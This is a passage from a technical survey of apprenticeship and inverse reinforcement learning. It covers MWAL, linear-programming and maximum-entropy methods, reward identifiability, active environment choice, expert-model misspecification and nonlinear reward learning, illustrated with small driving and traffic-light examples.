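T ≥ 9 ln k/(2(ε′(1−γ))²) and m ≥ 2 ln(2k/δ)/(ε′(1−γ))²,

where ε′ is one third of what remains of ε after subtracting the losses from imperfect planning, inexact feature totals, truncated recordings and an imperfect reward class.

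For the earlier example (64 features, γ = 0.99, a gap of 10 and 95% confidence), the theorem requires about 17,000 rounds and 14,000 trajectories if there are none of those losses. Abbeel and Ng's theorem required 100,000 trajectories. The number of features now appears only inside logarithms, so going from 64 features to 6,400 would about double the number of rounds, whereas the 2004 bound would grow more than a hundredfold.

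MWAL also works with a less accurate planner than the projection algorithm, which needs one accurate to about ε². The projection algorithm's weights shrink as the mix of policies approaches the expert, but MWAL's always sum to 1, so a planning error weakens MWAL's guarantee only by the size of that error.

All this assumes known transition probabilities. Syed and Schapire also sketch a version that estimates them from the expert's recordings. It models only the state-action pairs that the expert visits often and treats every other pair as leading to a dead state, so that the planner avoids them. The number of recordings required grows with the cube of the number of states, which is over four trillion for a grid of 16,384 cells. Unlike the 2004 guarantee, this version's guarantee depends on the size of the state space.

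### Learning from bad drivers

Syed and Schapire compared MWAL with the projection algorithm in a simulator with a three-lane highway and random traffic. They used three features: collision (0 in contact with another car, ½ otherwise), off-road (0 on the grass, ½ otherwise) and speed (½, ¾ or 1 for the three available speeds). One expert drove at top speed and didn't care about collisions. The second drove slowly, aimed at other cars and left the road on purpose.

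| Driver | Speed | Collisions per second | Off-road per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast expert | Fast | 1.1 | 0 |
| Projection, from the fast expert | Fast | 1.1 | 0 |
| MWAL, from the fast expert | Fast | 0.5 | 0 |
| Bad expert | Slow | 2.23 | 8.0 |
| Projection, from the bad expert | Slow | 2.23 | 8.0 |
| MWAL, from the bad expert | Medium | 0 | 0 |
| MWAL, no expert | Medium | 0 | 0 |

The projection algorithm reproduced both experts to the last reported digit, while MWAL almost entirely ignored the bad expert. A careful driver at medium speed beats the bad expert on all three features, so v* is positive and the theorem guarantees an improvement over that expert.

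With the fast expert, MWAL cut collisions from 1.1 to 0.5 per second. Syed explains that it kept its speed because the true weights might be all on speed, in which case any slower policy would do worse than the expert. That possibility also makes v* zero here, since the expert already drives at top speed and no policy can go faster. The theorem therefore doesn't guarantee the drop in collisions.

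In the last row, MWAL ran without any recordings. The expert's totals were set to zero, so it looked for the policy with the highest return under the worst possible weights. Syed and Schapire note that the resulting driver goes as fast as it can without risking a collision. The worst case alone doesn't determine that speed, because even the slowest car scores ½ on speed at every step, which is also the most a car can score on each of the other two features. Speed is therefore never the only lowest-scoring feature, and every careful driver, fast or slow, has the same worst-case return. MWAL returned a sensible one of these tied policies, which matters again in the comparison with linear programming below.

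The scale a designer chooses for a feature can therefore affect the outcome. Syed asks whether a learner would drive faster if its speed feature were in kilometres per hour instead of miles per hour, and shows that changing units can change which policy is best in the worst case. Multiplying features by positive constants can't make a zero v* positive, because a policy that beats the expert on every feature still does so after rescaling. But it can change the size of v* and the compromise between features.

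The experiment demonstrates the algorithm on one simulated road, with three features whose signs nobody would dispute. It shows that the algorithm can use correct signs, but doesn't test what happens when the designer gets one wrong.

### Giving up the signs

A designer who is unsure of a feature's sign can list both the feature and its negative. Doing this for all k features, and adding one feature that is always zero so that the other weights can sum to less than 1, gives 2k + 1 features. These can express every reward that Abbeel and Ng's weights could produce. The larger set requires little extra data or computation, since k appears only in logarithms.

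The main drawback of listing every feature along with its negative is that v* becomes zero. If the learner's total on a feature exceeds the expert's, its total on the negative falls short by the same amount, and the adversary puts all the weight there. The learner can then avoid a loss only by matching the expert's total exactly on every feature, which makes MWAL a feature-matching algorithm like those of 2004.

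A single doubtful feature reduces v* to zero, because the learner's lead on it must be zero and v* is at most the smallest lead. Doubt about one feature can also prevent the learner from improving on others. In the drifting driver example, the expert's totals are 4.75 for speed and 0.5 for time off the road. Suppose the designer lists speed both ways but still knows that leaving the road is bad. The learner must then match the expert's speed total. A car that stays on the road has a speed total of at least 5, so the learner has to spend some time on the verge to lower it. It needs at least 0.5 discounted visits there, the same as the expert, so it copies the drifting even though the designer has correctly told it that drifting is bad.

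Syed and colleagues suggest treating the number of features as a measure of the learner's ignorance. With one correctly signed feature, the reward is known and the task is ordinary planning. If each state-action pair has its own indicator feature, the learner knows essentially nothing about which policies are better. Then v* is zero even without the negatives, because every policy's discounted visits add up to 1/(1−γ), so a policy that visits one pair more often than the expert must visit another less often.

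### The floor under the guarantee

So far the true reward has been in the class. Suppose now that it isn't, and let w be the nonnegative weights summing to 1 that approximate it best, with an error of at most ε_R in any state. Because the weights are restricted in this way, ε_R can be positive even when the reward lies in the span of the features.

For any policy π, the approximation is off by at most ε_R at the first step, γε_R at the second, and so on, which gives

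|V(π) − w·μ(π)| ≤ ε_R(1 + γ + γ² + …) = ε_R/(1−γ).

The approximation may overrate the learner by this much and underrate the expert by this much. With perfect data and computation, the learner still satisfies w·μ(learner) ≥ w·μ_E + v*, so

V(learner) ≥ V(expert) + v* − 2ε_R/(1−γ).

The theorem's error bound cannot fall below its last term. More recordings and more rounds reduce the other terms but not this one, which contains neither m nor T. In the full theorem, if ε is smaller than this term, ε′ is negative and no amount of data is enough.

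For ε_R = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, the floor is 2 × 0.01/(1 − 0.99) = 2. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the largest possible return is 100, so an error of 0.01 per step can lower the return by 2% of the maximum. Whether that matters depends on how much the policies' returns differ. The loss is negligible if the expert earns 90 and a careless policy earns 30, but not if all reasonable policies earn between 89 and 91.

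Abbeel and Ng had already noted that an imperfect reward class weakens their result. According to Syed and Schapire, they said that a term of order ε_R should be added to the error bound. This is true for any fixed discount factor γ, but the order notation omits the constant 2/(1−γ), which is 20 for γ = 0.9, 200 for γ = 0.99 and 2,000 for γ = 0.999. In the example above, a reader who took the added term to be ε_R itself would expect a loss of about 0.01, while the theorem allows a loss of 2.

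Giving a feature the wrong sign is an extreme case of an imperfect class. Suppose the driver cares only about saving fuel, so the true reward is minus speed, but the designer lists speed as a good feature, along with minus off-road. No allowed weights produce a negative reward in the fast lane, where the true reward is −1, so ε_R is 1. With γ = 0.9 the floor is 20. Rewards between −1 and 1 give returns between −10 and 10, so no two policies can differ by more than 20 and every policy satisfies the guarantee. MWAL also does badly in practice here. If the expert is the drifting driver, then v* is 0.5 and MWAL returns the fast-lane policy, which earns −9.5 under the true reward, while the expert earns −4.75. A learner that matched the expert's totals would also have earned −4.75.

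Even a small error can make relying on feature signs worse than plain feature matching. The calm driver, who prefers the slow lane, has a reward that the two signed features approximate to within 0.1, and the floor is 2. If this driver keeps to the slow lane, MWAL still returns the fast lane, which has the higher speed total, and earns 1.1 compared with the driver's 2.0. Feature matching loses nothing here, because only keeping to the slow lane produces the driver's totals.

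### An example that reaches the floor

A small example shows that the bound can't be improved in general, even though the calm driver loses only 0.9 where the bound allows a loss of 2.

A controller sets the traffic signals at a crossing of two roads once. The features are whether the first road has a green light, whether the second road has one, and a constant 1. The reward is 1 if exactly one road has a green light and 0 otherwise, because cars collide if both are green and nobody moves if both are red. The expert tosses a coin to decide which road gets the green light. The learner tosses a coin to decide whether both roads get a green light or both get a red one.

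| | First road green | Second road green | Constant | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert: (1,0) or (0,1) | ½ | ½ | 1 | 1 |
| Learner: (0,0) or (1,1) | ½ | ½ | 1 | 0 |

The feature totals match exactly, yet the expert earns the highest possible return and the learner the lowest.

Any weighted sum of these features gives the same total over (0,0) and (1,1) as over (1,0) and (0,1). The true rewards of those two pairs sum to 0 and 2, so the four errors must add up to at least 2 in absolute value, and at least one must be ½ or more. The constant reward ½ is wrong by exactly ½ everywhere, so ε_R = ½. With the negatives and the zero feature on the list, this constant reward is in MWAL's class, and v* is zero. For a single decision γ is 0, and the floor is 2 × ½ = 1, which equals the gap between the two returns.

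If the controller faces the same choice at every step, the expert earns 1/(1−γ) and the learner still earns 0. The floor grows by the same factor, so the dependence on the horizon doesn't come from a loose proof. The example also works with a small error. If the reward is 0.51 when exactly one road has a green light and 0.49 otherwise, then ε_R = 0.01. At γ = 0.99 the expert earns 51 and the learner 49, and the gap of 2 is the figure computed above.

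Some matching learners do better. The expert's own policy has the same totals and loses nothing, but an algorithm given only the totals cannot distinguish it from the other matching policies. The recordings contain the missing information, since they never show two green lights at once, but averaging the features discards it.

A fourth feature, equal to 1 when both lights are green, would solve the problem. The reward is then the first feature plus the second minus twice the fourth. The expert's total on the new feature is 0 and the learner's is ½, so the two no longer match. The absolute values of the weights 1, 1 and −2 sum to 4, so the reward is four times one that respects the cap, and a guarantee of ε for capped rewards weakens to 4ε for this one.

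### One linear program instead of many rounds

MWAL solves a planning problem in every round. A year later, Syed and colleagues replaced all the rounds with a single linear program, which they call LPAL. Its unknowns are the learner's occupancy measure x and a number B. The program maximises B subject to two sets of constraints:

- For every feature i, the learner's total, Σ φ_i(s,a)x(s,a), is at least the expert's total plus B.
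- For every state, the discounted visits to it equal the probability of starting there plus γ times the visits that flow in from other states and from itself.

The first set needs only k constraints because, as Ho and colleagues point out, the worst case over nonnegative weights is always a single feature. The second set ensures that some policy produces x. The largest possible B is v*. The conversion used earlier for mixed policies turns x into a single policy, and the guarantee is the same as MWAL's.

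The linear program was much faster than MWAL. Syed and colleagues measured how long each took to reach 95% of the expert's return on grids like Abbeel and Ng's. On a grid of 256 by 256 cells with 64 regions, the linear program took 589 seconds and MWAL with its faster planner took 1,470. On a grid of 48 by 48 cells with one region per cell, the times were 11 and 1,402 seconds. They gave both algorithms the expert's exact totals, so the test compared computation time, not how much data each algorithm needs. The linear program needs an explicit table of transition probabilities, whereas MWAL can use any planner.

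The experts on these grids were optimal. Syed and colleagues then went back to the driving simulator with three experts, each perfect on one feature and mediocre on the other two, and averaged the returns over 10,000 random sets of weights.

| Expert | Expert's return | LPAL | MWAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always fast | 8.25 | 8.84 | 9.83 |
| Never collides | 6.32 | 7.26 | 8.76 |
| Never leaves the road | 7.49 | 8.12 | 9.74 |

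(The feature totals were at most 10, 5 and 5, so weights drawn evenly from those that sum to 1 could not give an average above 6.7. The random weights must have been larger than the theorem's, which doesn't affect the comparison within a row.)

Both algorithms beat the experts, but MWAL beat them by much more, even though the two have identical guarantees. Syed and colleagues describe the difference as a failure of the linear program to break ties well. Each expert does as well as possible on one feature, so v* is zero, and any policy that does no worse than the expert on every feature is a solution. In the car example with an expert in the slow lane, both the slow lane and the fast lane are solutions, and a solver may return either. MWAL returns the fast lane because it plans in each round for weights that are positive on every feature, so it always makes an improvement on one feature that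 doesn't worsen the others.

Syed offers a more formal explanation of MWAL's advantage. Among the policies that do best on their worst feature, one can prefer those that do best on their second-worst feature, then on their third-worst, and so on. Syed proves that the last policy MWAL computes approaches the optimum under this ordering, given a condition that rules out ties between features in the final result, and speculates that this property accounts for the advantage. The experiments are consistent with this explanation but don't rule out others.

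### A hull or a box

Work that treats the problem as optimisation still commonly restricts rewards to weighted averages of known vectors. Junca and Leiva (2025), in *Apprenticeship learning with prior beliefs using inverse optimization*, question whether this restriction is worthwhile. They work with costs instead of rewards, so lower is better. The usual class is a convex hull, the set of all weighted averages of a few given cost vectors, and it corresponds to Syed and Schapire's class. Junca and Leiva's alternative is a box that contains every assignment of costs between −1 and 1 to state-action pairs, and it requires no features.

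Junca and Leiva compared the two classes on a stock-control problem. A shop that can hold 15 units decides each day how many to order, and daily demand is random with a mean of 10. The true cost combines three vectors, for ordering, storage and sales, so the learner has three weights to find with the hull, while the box has one unknown cost per state-action pair. The expert was optimal. They ran the same solver, a stochastic gradient method, for 10,000 iterations on each class.

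The weights in the hull settled faster. On small problems the learned policies had similar true costs, but as the number of states grew, the policies from the box did better. This is surprising, since the hull has the correct features and far fewer unknowns. The difference probably comes from how close the solver gets to an exact solution within its 10,000 iterations, because an exact solution would be optimal in either case. With sales counted as a negative cost, the true cost is a positive multiple of a weighted average of the three vectors. An exact solution for the hull is at least as good as the expert on all three, so it is optimal. An exact solution for the box reproduces the expert's occupancy measure, so it is optimal too. Junca and Leiva also suspect the randomness of the algorithm, to which the hull may be too rigid to adapt.

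The comparison also leaves out the case of a bad expert, for which Syed and Schapire designed their class. The box contains the negative of every cost in it, so the worst case over the box is zero only for a learner that copies the expert completely. Copying is right when the expert is optimal. When the expert is bad, the hull's built-in signs would let the learner improve on the demonstrations, but the box alone would not.

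For bad experts, Junca and Leiva add another form of prior knowledge, the designer's rough guess at the whole cost vector. A penalty with strength α keeps the learned cost near this guess. In one test, the expert acted as if storage cost 8 per unit instead of the true 0.5 and ordering cost 5 instead of 3, so it kept too little stock. The guess was 2 for storage, 4 for ordering and 14 for the sale price, which was actually 15. The learned policy matched the optimal one except that it ordered one or two units when the shop was nearly full.

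A numerical guess, unlike a sign, can be moderately wrong and still help. However, the accompanying theorem bounds the learner's performance against the expert's under the learned cost, which may differ from the true one, so it lacks the comparison that Syed and Schapire's theorem provides. The penalty also slows the computation, adding a term to the bound on the number of iterations that grows with α² times the cube of the number of states.

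## Maximum entropy and which weights the data can identify (2008 onward)

As the crossing in the last section showed, very different policies can have the same feature totals. Any mix of two such policies also has those totals, so usually infinitely many policies match. In 2008, Brian Ziebart and colleagues proposed choosing the matching distribution with the highest entropy. The entropy of a distribution P is −Σ P log P, and it is largest when all outcomes are equally likely. Choosing this way therefore adds as few assumptions as possible beyond the totals.

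At the crossing, each road must have a green light half the time. The highest-entropy distribution that satisfies this gives each of the four combinations of lights a probability of ¼, so the two lights are independent. Its average reward is ½, compared with 1 for the expert and 0 for the worst matching controller.

### The exponential form

Suppose that the environment is deterministic, so the driver's actions fix the whole route. Let f(ζ) be the feature totals of a route ζ. We want the probabilities P(ζ) with the highest entropy for which the average totals, Σ P(ζ)f(ζ), equal the expert's totals μ_E and the probabilities sum to 1. Give the constraint on the totals a multiplier w, with one number per feature, and the constraint on the sum a multiplier c. Setting the derivative with respect to each P(ζ) to zero gives

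−log P(ζ) − 1 + w·f(ζ) − c = 0,

and therefore

P(ζ) = exp(w·f(ζ))/Z(w), where Z(w) is the sum of exp(w·f(ζ)) over all routes.

The multipliers act as reward weights. Routes with the same reward are equally likely, and a route with one more unit of reward than another is about 2.7 times as likely. The reward is a weighted sum of the features because the constraints are on the features' averages, not because the derivation assumed a linear reward.

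To find the weights, one maximises the average log-probability of the recorded routes, w·μ̂_E − log Z(w), where μ̂_E is the average of the recorded totals. The derivative of log Z(w) is the model's own average totals, μ(w), so the gradient is

μ̂_E − μ(w),

the expert's features minus the model's. The function is concave, so if the gradient is zero anywhere, it is zero at the maximum, and there the model matches the recorded totals. The feature-matching bound for linear rewards then applies to the learned policy.

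Suppose a driver chooses a position once per trip and takes the fast lane on 60% of trips, the slow lane on 30% and the verge on 10%. The driver's average features are 0.75 for speed and 0.1 for being off the road. With zero weights, the model gives each position a probability of ⅓, so its averages are 0.5 and 0.33. The gradient is therefore (0.25, −0.23), and following it raises the weight on speed and lowers the weight on being off the road. The gradient reaches zero at w = (1.39, −0.41), where the three exponentials are 4, 2 and 0.67, in the same 6:3:1 ratio as the driver's choices.

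A driver who never touches the verge is harder to match, because any finite weights give driving on the verge some probability. The model's off-road total approaches zero only as the off-road weight goes to minus infinity. Capping the weights keeps them finite but leaves a small mismatch in the totals.

### When chance affects the outcome

The exponential form can go wrong in a random environment because it treats chance outcomes as if a person could choose them. Suppose a driver can take a safe route with a reward of 5 or a gamble with a 1% chance of a reward of 10 and a 99% chance of 0. If we weight each outcome by its probability times the exponential of its reward, the gamble gets 0.99 + 0.01 × e¹⁰ ≈ 221 and the safe route gets e⁵ ≈ 148. The model then predicts that the driver gambles 60% of the time, even though the gamble's average reward is only 0.1.

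Ziebart and colleagues' later version, maximum causal entropy (2010), counts only the entropy of the driver's actions. The resulting policy is

π(a|s) = exp((Q(s,a) − V(s))/β), with V(s) = β log Σ exp(Q(s,a)/β), summed over actions.

Here Q(s,a) is the immediate reward plus the expected value of V at the next state. The temperature β sets how randomly the driver acts. With β = 1, the gamble's probability falls to 0.7%. As β approaches zero, the policy approaches an optimal one. An expert who follows this formula is called soft-optimal.

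Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, analyse the loss that goes with this model, for tasks with a fixed number of steps and no discounting. Let J*(w) be the highest achievable value of expected reward plus β times the entropy of the actions. The loss is

L(w) = J*(w) − w·μ̂_E.

J*(w) is a maximum of functions that are linear in w, so the loss is convex. Its gradient is μ(w) − μ̂_E, so minimising it still matches the expert's totals.

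Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show that maximising the probability of the expert's recorded actions differs from optimising L(w) by a luck term, which compares the value of each state the expert reached with the value expected beforehand. The term is always zero in a deterministic environment and averages to zero with unlimited data. With finite data from a random environment, it can make the likelihood problem much harder. In their two-step example, the negative log-likelihood is 1.29 and 1.48 at two sets of weights but 1.64 halfway between them, so a downhill search is not guaranteed to find the best weights. The best weights for L(w) match the recorded totals exactly unless a cap on the weights prevents this, but the best weights for the likelihood may not.

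### Features that rise together

A learner can match the totals with the wrong weights, and those weights can cause large losses once the environment changes, as in the roadworks example in the first section.

Suppose roads have two features, fast and smooth, each 0 or 1. In the training city, the driver always chooses between a fast, smooth road and a slow, rough one. In a new city, the choice is between a fast, rough road and a slow, smooth one. With β = 1, soft-optimal drivers choose as follows.

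| Weights (fast, smooth) | Takes the fast road in the training city | Takes the fast road in the new city |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 73% | 73% |
| (0, 1) | 73% | 27% |
| (½, ½) | 73% | 50% |

The training recordings determine only the sum of the two weights. A gradient method that starts both weights at zero ends at (½, ½) because the gradients for the two weights are always equal, so the even split comes from the starting point rather than the driver's behaviour.

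This problem appears in the Hessian H, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, which measures how sharply the loss curves in each direction. In a deterministic environment, H is the covariance matrix of the model's feature totals divided by β. For the training city, all four entries of H are 0.197. Multiplying H by (1, −1) gives zero, so moving weight from one feature to the other doesn't change the loss. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that two weight vectors produce the same behaviour exactly when their difference lies in the kernel of H, the set of directions that H maps to zero.

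They also prove that the kernel is the same for all weights. An analyst can therefore find the undetermined directions before recording any demonstrations, by simulating a policy that acts at random. If the environment is also random, the calculation has to exclude the variation in the totals that comes from the environment.

Restricting the reward to a few features reduces the number of undetermined directions. To see by how much, consider the car with three positions from the first section and suppose that we know a soft-optimal driver's policy exactly. Rearranging the formula for the policy gives

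R(s,a) = β log π(a|s) + V(s) − γ × (expected V at the next state).

Any choice of V gives a reward under which this policy is soft-optimal, so the reward has one free number per state. Changing V changes the reward by potential shaping, which adds an amount that depends on the current state and subtracts the discounted amount for the next state. Over a whole drive, these amounts therefore cancel, except the one for the starting state.

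How much of this freedom remains depends on the features:

- With one feature for each of the nine state-action pairs, three directions are undetermined, one per position.
- With one feature for each position, the reward can't depend on the action, so V can only change by the same amount everywhere. The only undetermined direction is adding a constant to all rewards.
- With speed and being off the road as the only features, no choice of weights adds a nonzero constant, so the policy determines both weights.

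The road example also has two features, yet one direction in weight space remains undetermined. Having few features therefore does not guarantee identifiability, which also depends on whether the expert's available choices ever separate the features.

In the car example, the policy determines both weights only because the driver is soft-optimal. An optimal driver who always keeps to the slow lane could have any speed weight that is zero or negative, as the first section showed. A soft-optimal driver sometimes makes mistakes, and their frequencies show how much reward each one loses. But the data determine only the ratio of the weights to the temperature β, so the analyst has to know or fix β to get the scale of the reward.

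### How fast the weights converge

How many recordings does it take to pin the weights down? Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour assume bounded features, a cap on the weights and no undetermined directions. If there are undetermined directions, the analysis extends to the remaining ones. Let w* be the weights that minimise the loss with unlimited data, and ŵ the weights from m recordings. Once m is large enough, with high probability,

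(ŵ − w*)·H(ŵ − w*) = O(d*/m),

apart from a term that shrinks as 1/m². H is the Hessian at w*. The effective dimension d* compares the variation in the expert's feature totals with the curvature of the loss. If the environment is deterministic and the expert is soft-optimal for a reward in the span, d* equals βk, where k is the number of features. The paper also proves that no method can beat this rate by more than logarithmic factors in that case, even if it already knows the weights to within a small region. In random environments, d* can be larger, and researchers don't know whether any practical algorithm achieves the best possible rate.

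The bound is on a squared error, so the error in the weights shrinks as 1/√m. The 1/m rate carries over to the score that a soft-optimal expert maximises, expected reward plus β times entropy, because a small departure from the maximum lowers the score by an amount roughly proportional to the square of the departure. In the training city, if the fast, smooth road has a true reward of 1 and the learner estimates 0.9, the learner takes that road 71.1% of the time instead of 73.1%. Its expected reward is 0.020 lower than the driver's, but its reward plus entropy is only 0.001 lower. With an estimate of 0.99, the shortfalls are 0.002 and 0.00001. The gap in reward alone, which the earlier theorems bound, shrinks in proportion to the error in the weights, so its rate is still only 1/√m.

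The error weighted by H can also be small when the estimated weights are far off in directions with little curvature. Suppose each recording contains 99 choices like those in the training city and one like that in the new city, and the driver's weights are (1, 0). After 100 recordings, the typical error is about 0.02 in the sum of the weights but 0.23 in their difference. Making the difference as accurate as the sum would take 99 times as many recordings. The number of recordings needed before the theorem applies also grows as the smallest curvature shrinks.

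The theorem still holds when no weights reproduce the expert's behaviour. The learner then converges just as fast to the best-fitting weights, but its behaviour still differs from the expert's no matter how much data it has. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour present no experiments, so it is unclear how soon the faster rate appears in practice.

### Choosing where to record the expert

Recording the expert in a second environment can determine a direction that the first left undetermined. For a driver with weights (1, 0), the Hessian in the new city is 0.197 times the matrix with 1 on the diagonal and −1 elsewhere. Adding the training city's Hessian gives 0.393 times the identity matrix, so the objective curves equally in every direction and recordings from both cities determine both weights.

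*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* gives a method for choosing such environments when demonstrations are hard to collect. The learner has a list of environments that share one linear reward. It cycles through the list once to estimate the weights roughly, then repeatedly requests demonstrations in the environment whose Hessian, at the current estimate, adds the most curvature relative to what earlier demonstrations provided.

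After N demonstrations in total, the learner's shortfall in reward plus entropy is of order d*·d_U/N, up to logarithmic factors, in every environment on the list. Here d_U is the number of directions that the environments on the list can together determine. The length of the list affects only the initial cycling phase.

For an environment that isn't on the list, the bound has an extra term that more demonstrations don't reduce. It is proportional to the curvature of that environment in directions the list leaves undetermined, times the square of the cap on the weights. A learner that records trips only in the training city therefore can't rely on its reward in the new one, however many it records.

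The experiments used random environments with 20 states, five actions and one feature for each state-action pair. Each list contained 10 environments, and each method received 100 demonstrations. The table gives 100 times the largest shortfall over 1,000 environments not on the list. In the "evenly different" lists, rewards transferred about equally badly between any two environments, while in the "unevenly different" lists some pairs were much more alike than others.

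| Method | Evenly different environments | Unevenly different environments |
|---|---|---|
| Active choice from the start | 2.86 | 12.63 |
| Cycling first, then active choice | 2.93 | 13.63 |
| Cycling throughout | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| Reward learned in one environment | 18.18 | 24.36 |
| Actions copied from one environment | 15.05 | 20.01 |

Varying the environment had the largest effect when the environments differed from one another to a similar degree. In both columns, a reward learned in a single environment transferred worse than simply copying the expert's actions, so learning a reward doesn't by itself make behaviour transferable. Actively choosing the environments helped most when they differed unevenly, because some were then much more informative than others.

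In a second test with 100 mazes, active choice from the start did as well with 20 demonstrations as cycling did with 100. The active method often chose mazes in which walls blocked every goal. A soft-optimal expert moves at random in such mazes, which shows that all the reachable cells have the same reward.

The theorem doesn't explain these results, because at the experiments' settings (100 steps per demonstration and a temperature of 1/20), meeting its condition for ending the cycling phase would take more than a million demonstrations. The experimenters instead tuned the length of that phase, and omitting the phase worked best in the table. The theory gives a sensible rule for choosing environments, but the experiments are better evidence of how much that rule saves.

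### When the model of the expert is wrong

So far, the inferred weights have depended on the assumption that the expert is soft-optimal. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2023) ask how far a real expert can depart from the assumed model before the inferred reward becomes misleading. They write f(R) for the policy the learner expects from an expert with reward R, and g(R) for the policy that expert actually follows. If the true reward is R*, a learner with unlimited data finds a reward R′ for which f(R′) = g(R*). The model f is robust to g if every such R′ is equivalent to R*.

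They use two standards of equivalence. The weaker one requires two rewards to have the same optimal policies, and the stricter one requires them to rank all policies in the same order. They prove that two rewards rank all policies alike exactly when they differ only by some combination of potential shaping, multiplying by a positive number, and moving reward between possible next states without changing its expected value.

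If the model f identifies the reward up to equivalence when it is correct, then it is robust to g exactly when g(R) = f(t(R)) for some transformation t that always yields an equivalent reward. This excludes the trivial case in which f and g agree. An expert who behaves according to g must therefore act, for each reward R, as the model predicts for a reward equivalent to R.

A soft-optimal model is robust to a wrong temperature even under the stricter standard. Its policy depends only on R/β, so an expert who acts at twice the assumed temperature looks like one with half the reward, and halving a reward doesn't change how it ranks policies. By contrast, a model that assumes optimal behaviour and predicts the whole set of optimal policies isn't robust to any departure under the weaker standard, because every reward transformation that preserves the optimal policies leaves its prediction unchanged.

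If an expert's mistakes don't follow the pattern the learner assumes, the learner can infer seriously wrong weights. Suppose the hurried driver, with weights of 0.2 on speed and −0.8 on being off the road, makes a single choice of position. On 90% of trips this driver takes the fast lane, and on the rest picks one of the three positions at random. The driver therefore ends up in the fast lane on 93.3% of trips and in each of the other two positions on 3.3%. A learner that assumes a soft-optimal driver with β = 1 fits these frequencies perfectly with weights of 6.66 on speed and 3.33 on being off the road. It infers that the driver likes being off the road because it assumes that positions chosen equally often have equal reward.

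When all three positions are open, the learner behaves exactly like the driver. Its reward also meets the weaker standard, because the fast lane is still best, but not the stricter one. If roadworks close the fast lane, the driver takes the slow lane 95% of the time and earns 0.055 on average, while the learner chooses the slow lane and the verge equally often and earns an average of −0.35.

Skalse and Abate's standards are all-or-nothing, so misranking two nearly equal policies is as much a failure as this driver's case. Their definition also covers only experts whose behaviour the model can reproduce exactly for some reward. With few features, the model often can't reproduce a real person's behaviour exactly, and the learner then returns the best fit.

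*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* measures the loss instead, through the term for the expert's suboptimality mentioned in the first section, which more demonstrations can't remove. The result requires the expert to be exactly soft-optimal for the same reward in every environment, and that reward must be close to the true one. At the experiments' settings, "close" means the two weight vectors differ by at most about 0.000005 in the directions the list can determine, when the true vector can have a length of up to 1. The experts in the experiments were exactly soft-optimal for the true reward, so the experiments don't show how the method performs under larger departures.

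A wrong model of the expert and wrong features cause different failures and need different remedies. The hurried driver's reward is already in the span of the features, so adding more features would not correct the learner's wrong model of how drivers choose. If the learner matches the feature totals, the bound on its gap to the expert still holds on the original road, because it doesn't depend on how the expert chooses.

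At the crossing, the features cause the gap, which is large even where the learner recorded the expert. The best-fitting weights are zero, which describe a controller with no preferences, and more recordings do not correct them. With the feature for two green lights added, the only distribution that matches all the totals gives exactly one road a green light, with equal chances for each.

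## Nonlinear rewards and what they give up (2010 onward)

At the crossing, adding one feature, equal to 1 when both lights are green, removes the gap between the learner and the expert. But the designer has to think of that feature, and researchers disagree about whether this counts against linear rewards. Abbeel and Ng held that linearity restricts little when the features are rich enough, since a feature can be any function of the state, including a nonlinear one. Daniel Brown and Scott Niekum, who later proved bounds for learners with linear rewards, defend linearity with the same argument. Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, object that a linear class is often too small to explain an expert's behavior unless the designer chooses the features very carefully.

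### Whether linearity is a restriction

A weighted sum of features can express any reward function if each state-action pair has its own indicator feature.

Using an indicator for each cell and action weakens the guarantee, however. On the grid of 128 by 128 cells, a reward of 1 throughout one region needs a single weight of 1 on that region's feature, but 1,024 weights of 1 on the indicators. Abbeel and Ng's theorem caps the weights, so a guarantee of ε becomes 1,024ε for this reward. The required number of recordings grows with 1/ε², so restoring the original guarantee takes about a million times as many. The learner also can no longer generalise to cells the expert never visited, because the weight on one cell's indicator does not affect the reward in any other cell.

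Ho and Ermon object that if the expert's true cost (negative reward) lies outside the class, a learner can do better than the expert on every cost in the class without behaving like the expert. This is less serious than it sounds if the aim is a good return, because the loss is at most 2ε_R/(1−γ), which may be small. If the aim is to reproduce behaviour, the problem is wider than they suggest, because even when the true reward is in the span, a learner can match the drifting driver's totals by spending one whole drive in 18 on the verge.

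Their practical complaint is harder to answer, because good features take work and knowledge of the task. A reward learned from human table tennis players, for example, used the distance between the ball and the opponent's elbow as a feature. Since any reward is linear once someone has found the right features, the dispute is mostly about whether people or algorithms should find them. The methods below try to find them from the recordings.

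### Regression trees and Gaussian processes

*Feature Construction for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Levine, Popović and Koltun, 2010) starts from a large collection of simple component features and builds logical conjunctions of the ones that matter to the expert's behaviour. The method alternates between two steps. First, a quadratic program assigns each state a reward so that the expert's actions are optimal and the rewards stay close to what the current features can express. A regression tree then fits these rewards by splitting the states on one component at a time, and its leaves become the features for the next round.

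At the crossing, a tree that splits on the first light and then on the second has four leaves, one of which is the missing feature for two green lights. The representation error falls from ½ to 0. A procedure that stops when a split brings no immediate improvement would miss this tree, because splitting on either light alone leaves an average reward of ½ on both sides. Trees can also become large. If the reward depended on a joint pattern of 20 lights, the tree could need about a million leaves.

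Each conjunction refers to components rather than particular states, so the learned reward can be used in a new environment. Levine and colleagues demonstrated their learned driving policies and those from Abbeel and Ng's algorithm on a stretch of highway that they had not used for training.

A year later, Levine, Popović and Koltun (2011), in *Nonlinear Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Gaussian Processes*, replaced the tree with a smooth function. A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions under which similar inputs tend to have similar outputs. The method chooses a set of reference points, for instance the feature values of the states in the recordings, and treats the rewards u at those points as unknown. The reward of any state s is then

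R(s) = k(s)·K⁻¹u,

where k(s) lists the similarities between s and the reference points, and K contains the similarities among the reference points themselves. The fit maximises the log-probability of the recordings under this reward plus the log-probability of u and the similarity settings under the Gaussian process. Those settings include how much each feature counts, so the method can learn to ignore irrelevant features.

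For example, suppose a driver always keeps to the slow lane, the slow lane is the only reference point, and its fitted reward is 0.2. Let the similarity of two positions be exp(−2d²), where d is the distance between their features. The table compares the resulting rewards with the calm driver's rewards and with a linear reward from the first section that also explains the recordings.

| Reward | Fast lane | Slow lane | Verge |
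|---|---|---|---|
| Calm driver's true reward | 0.1 | 0.2 | −0.8 |
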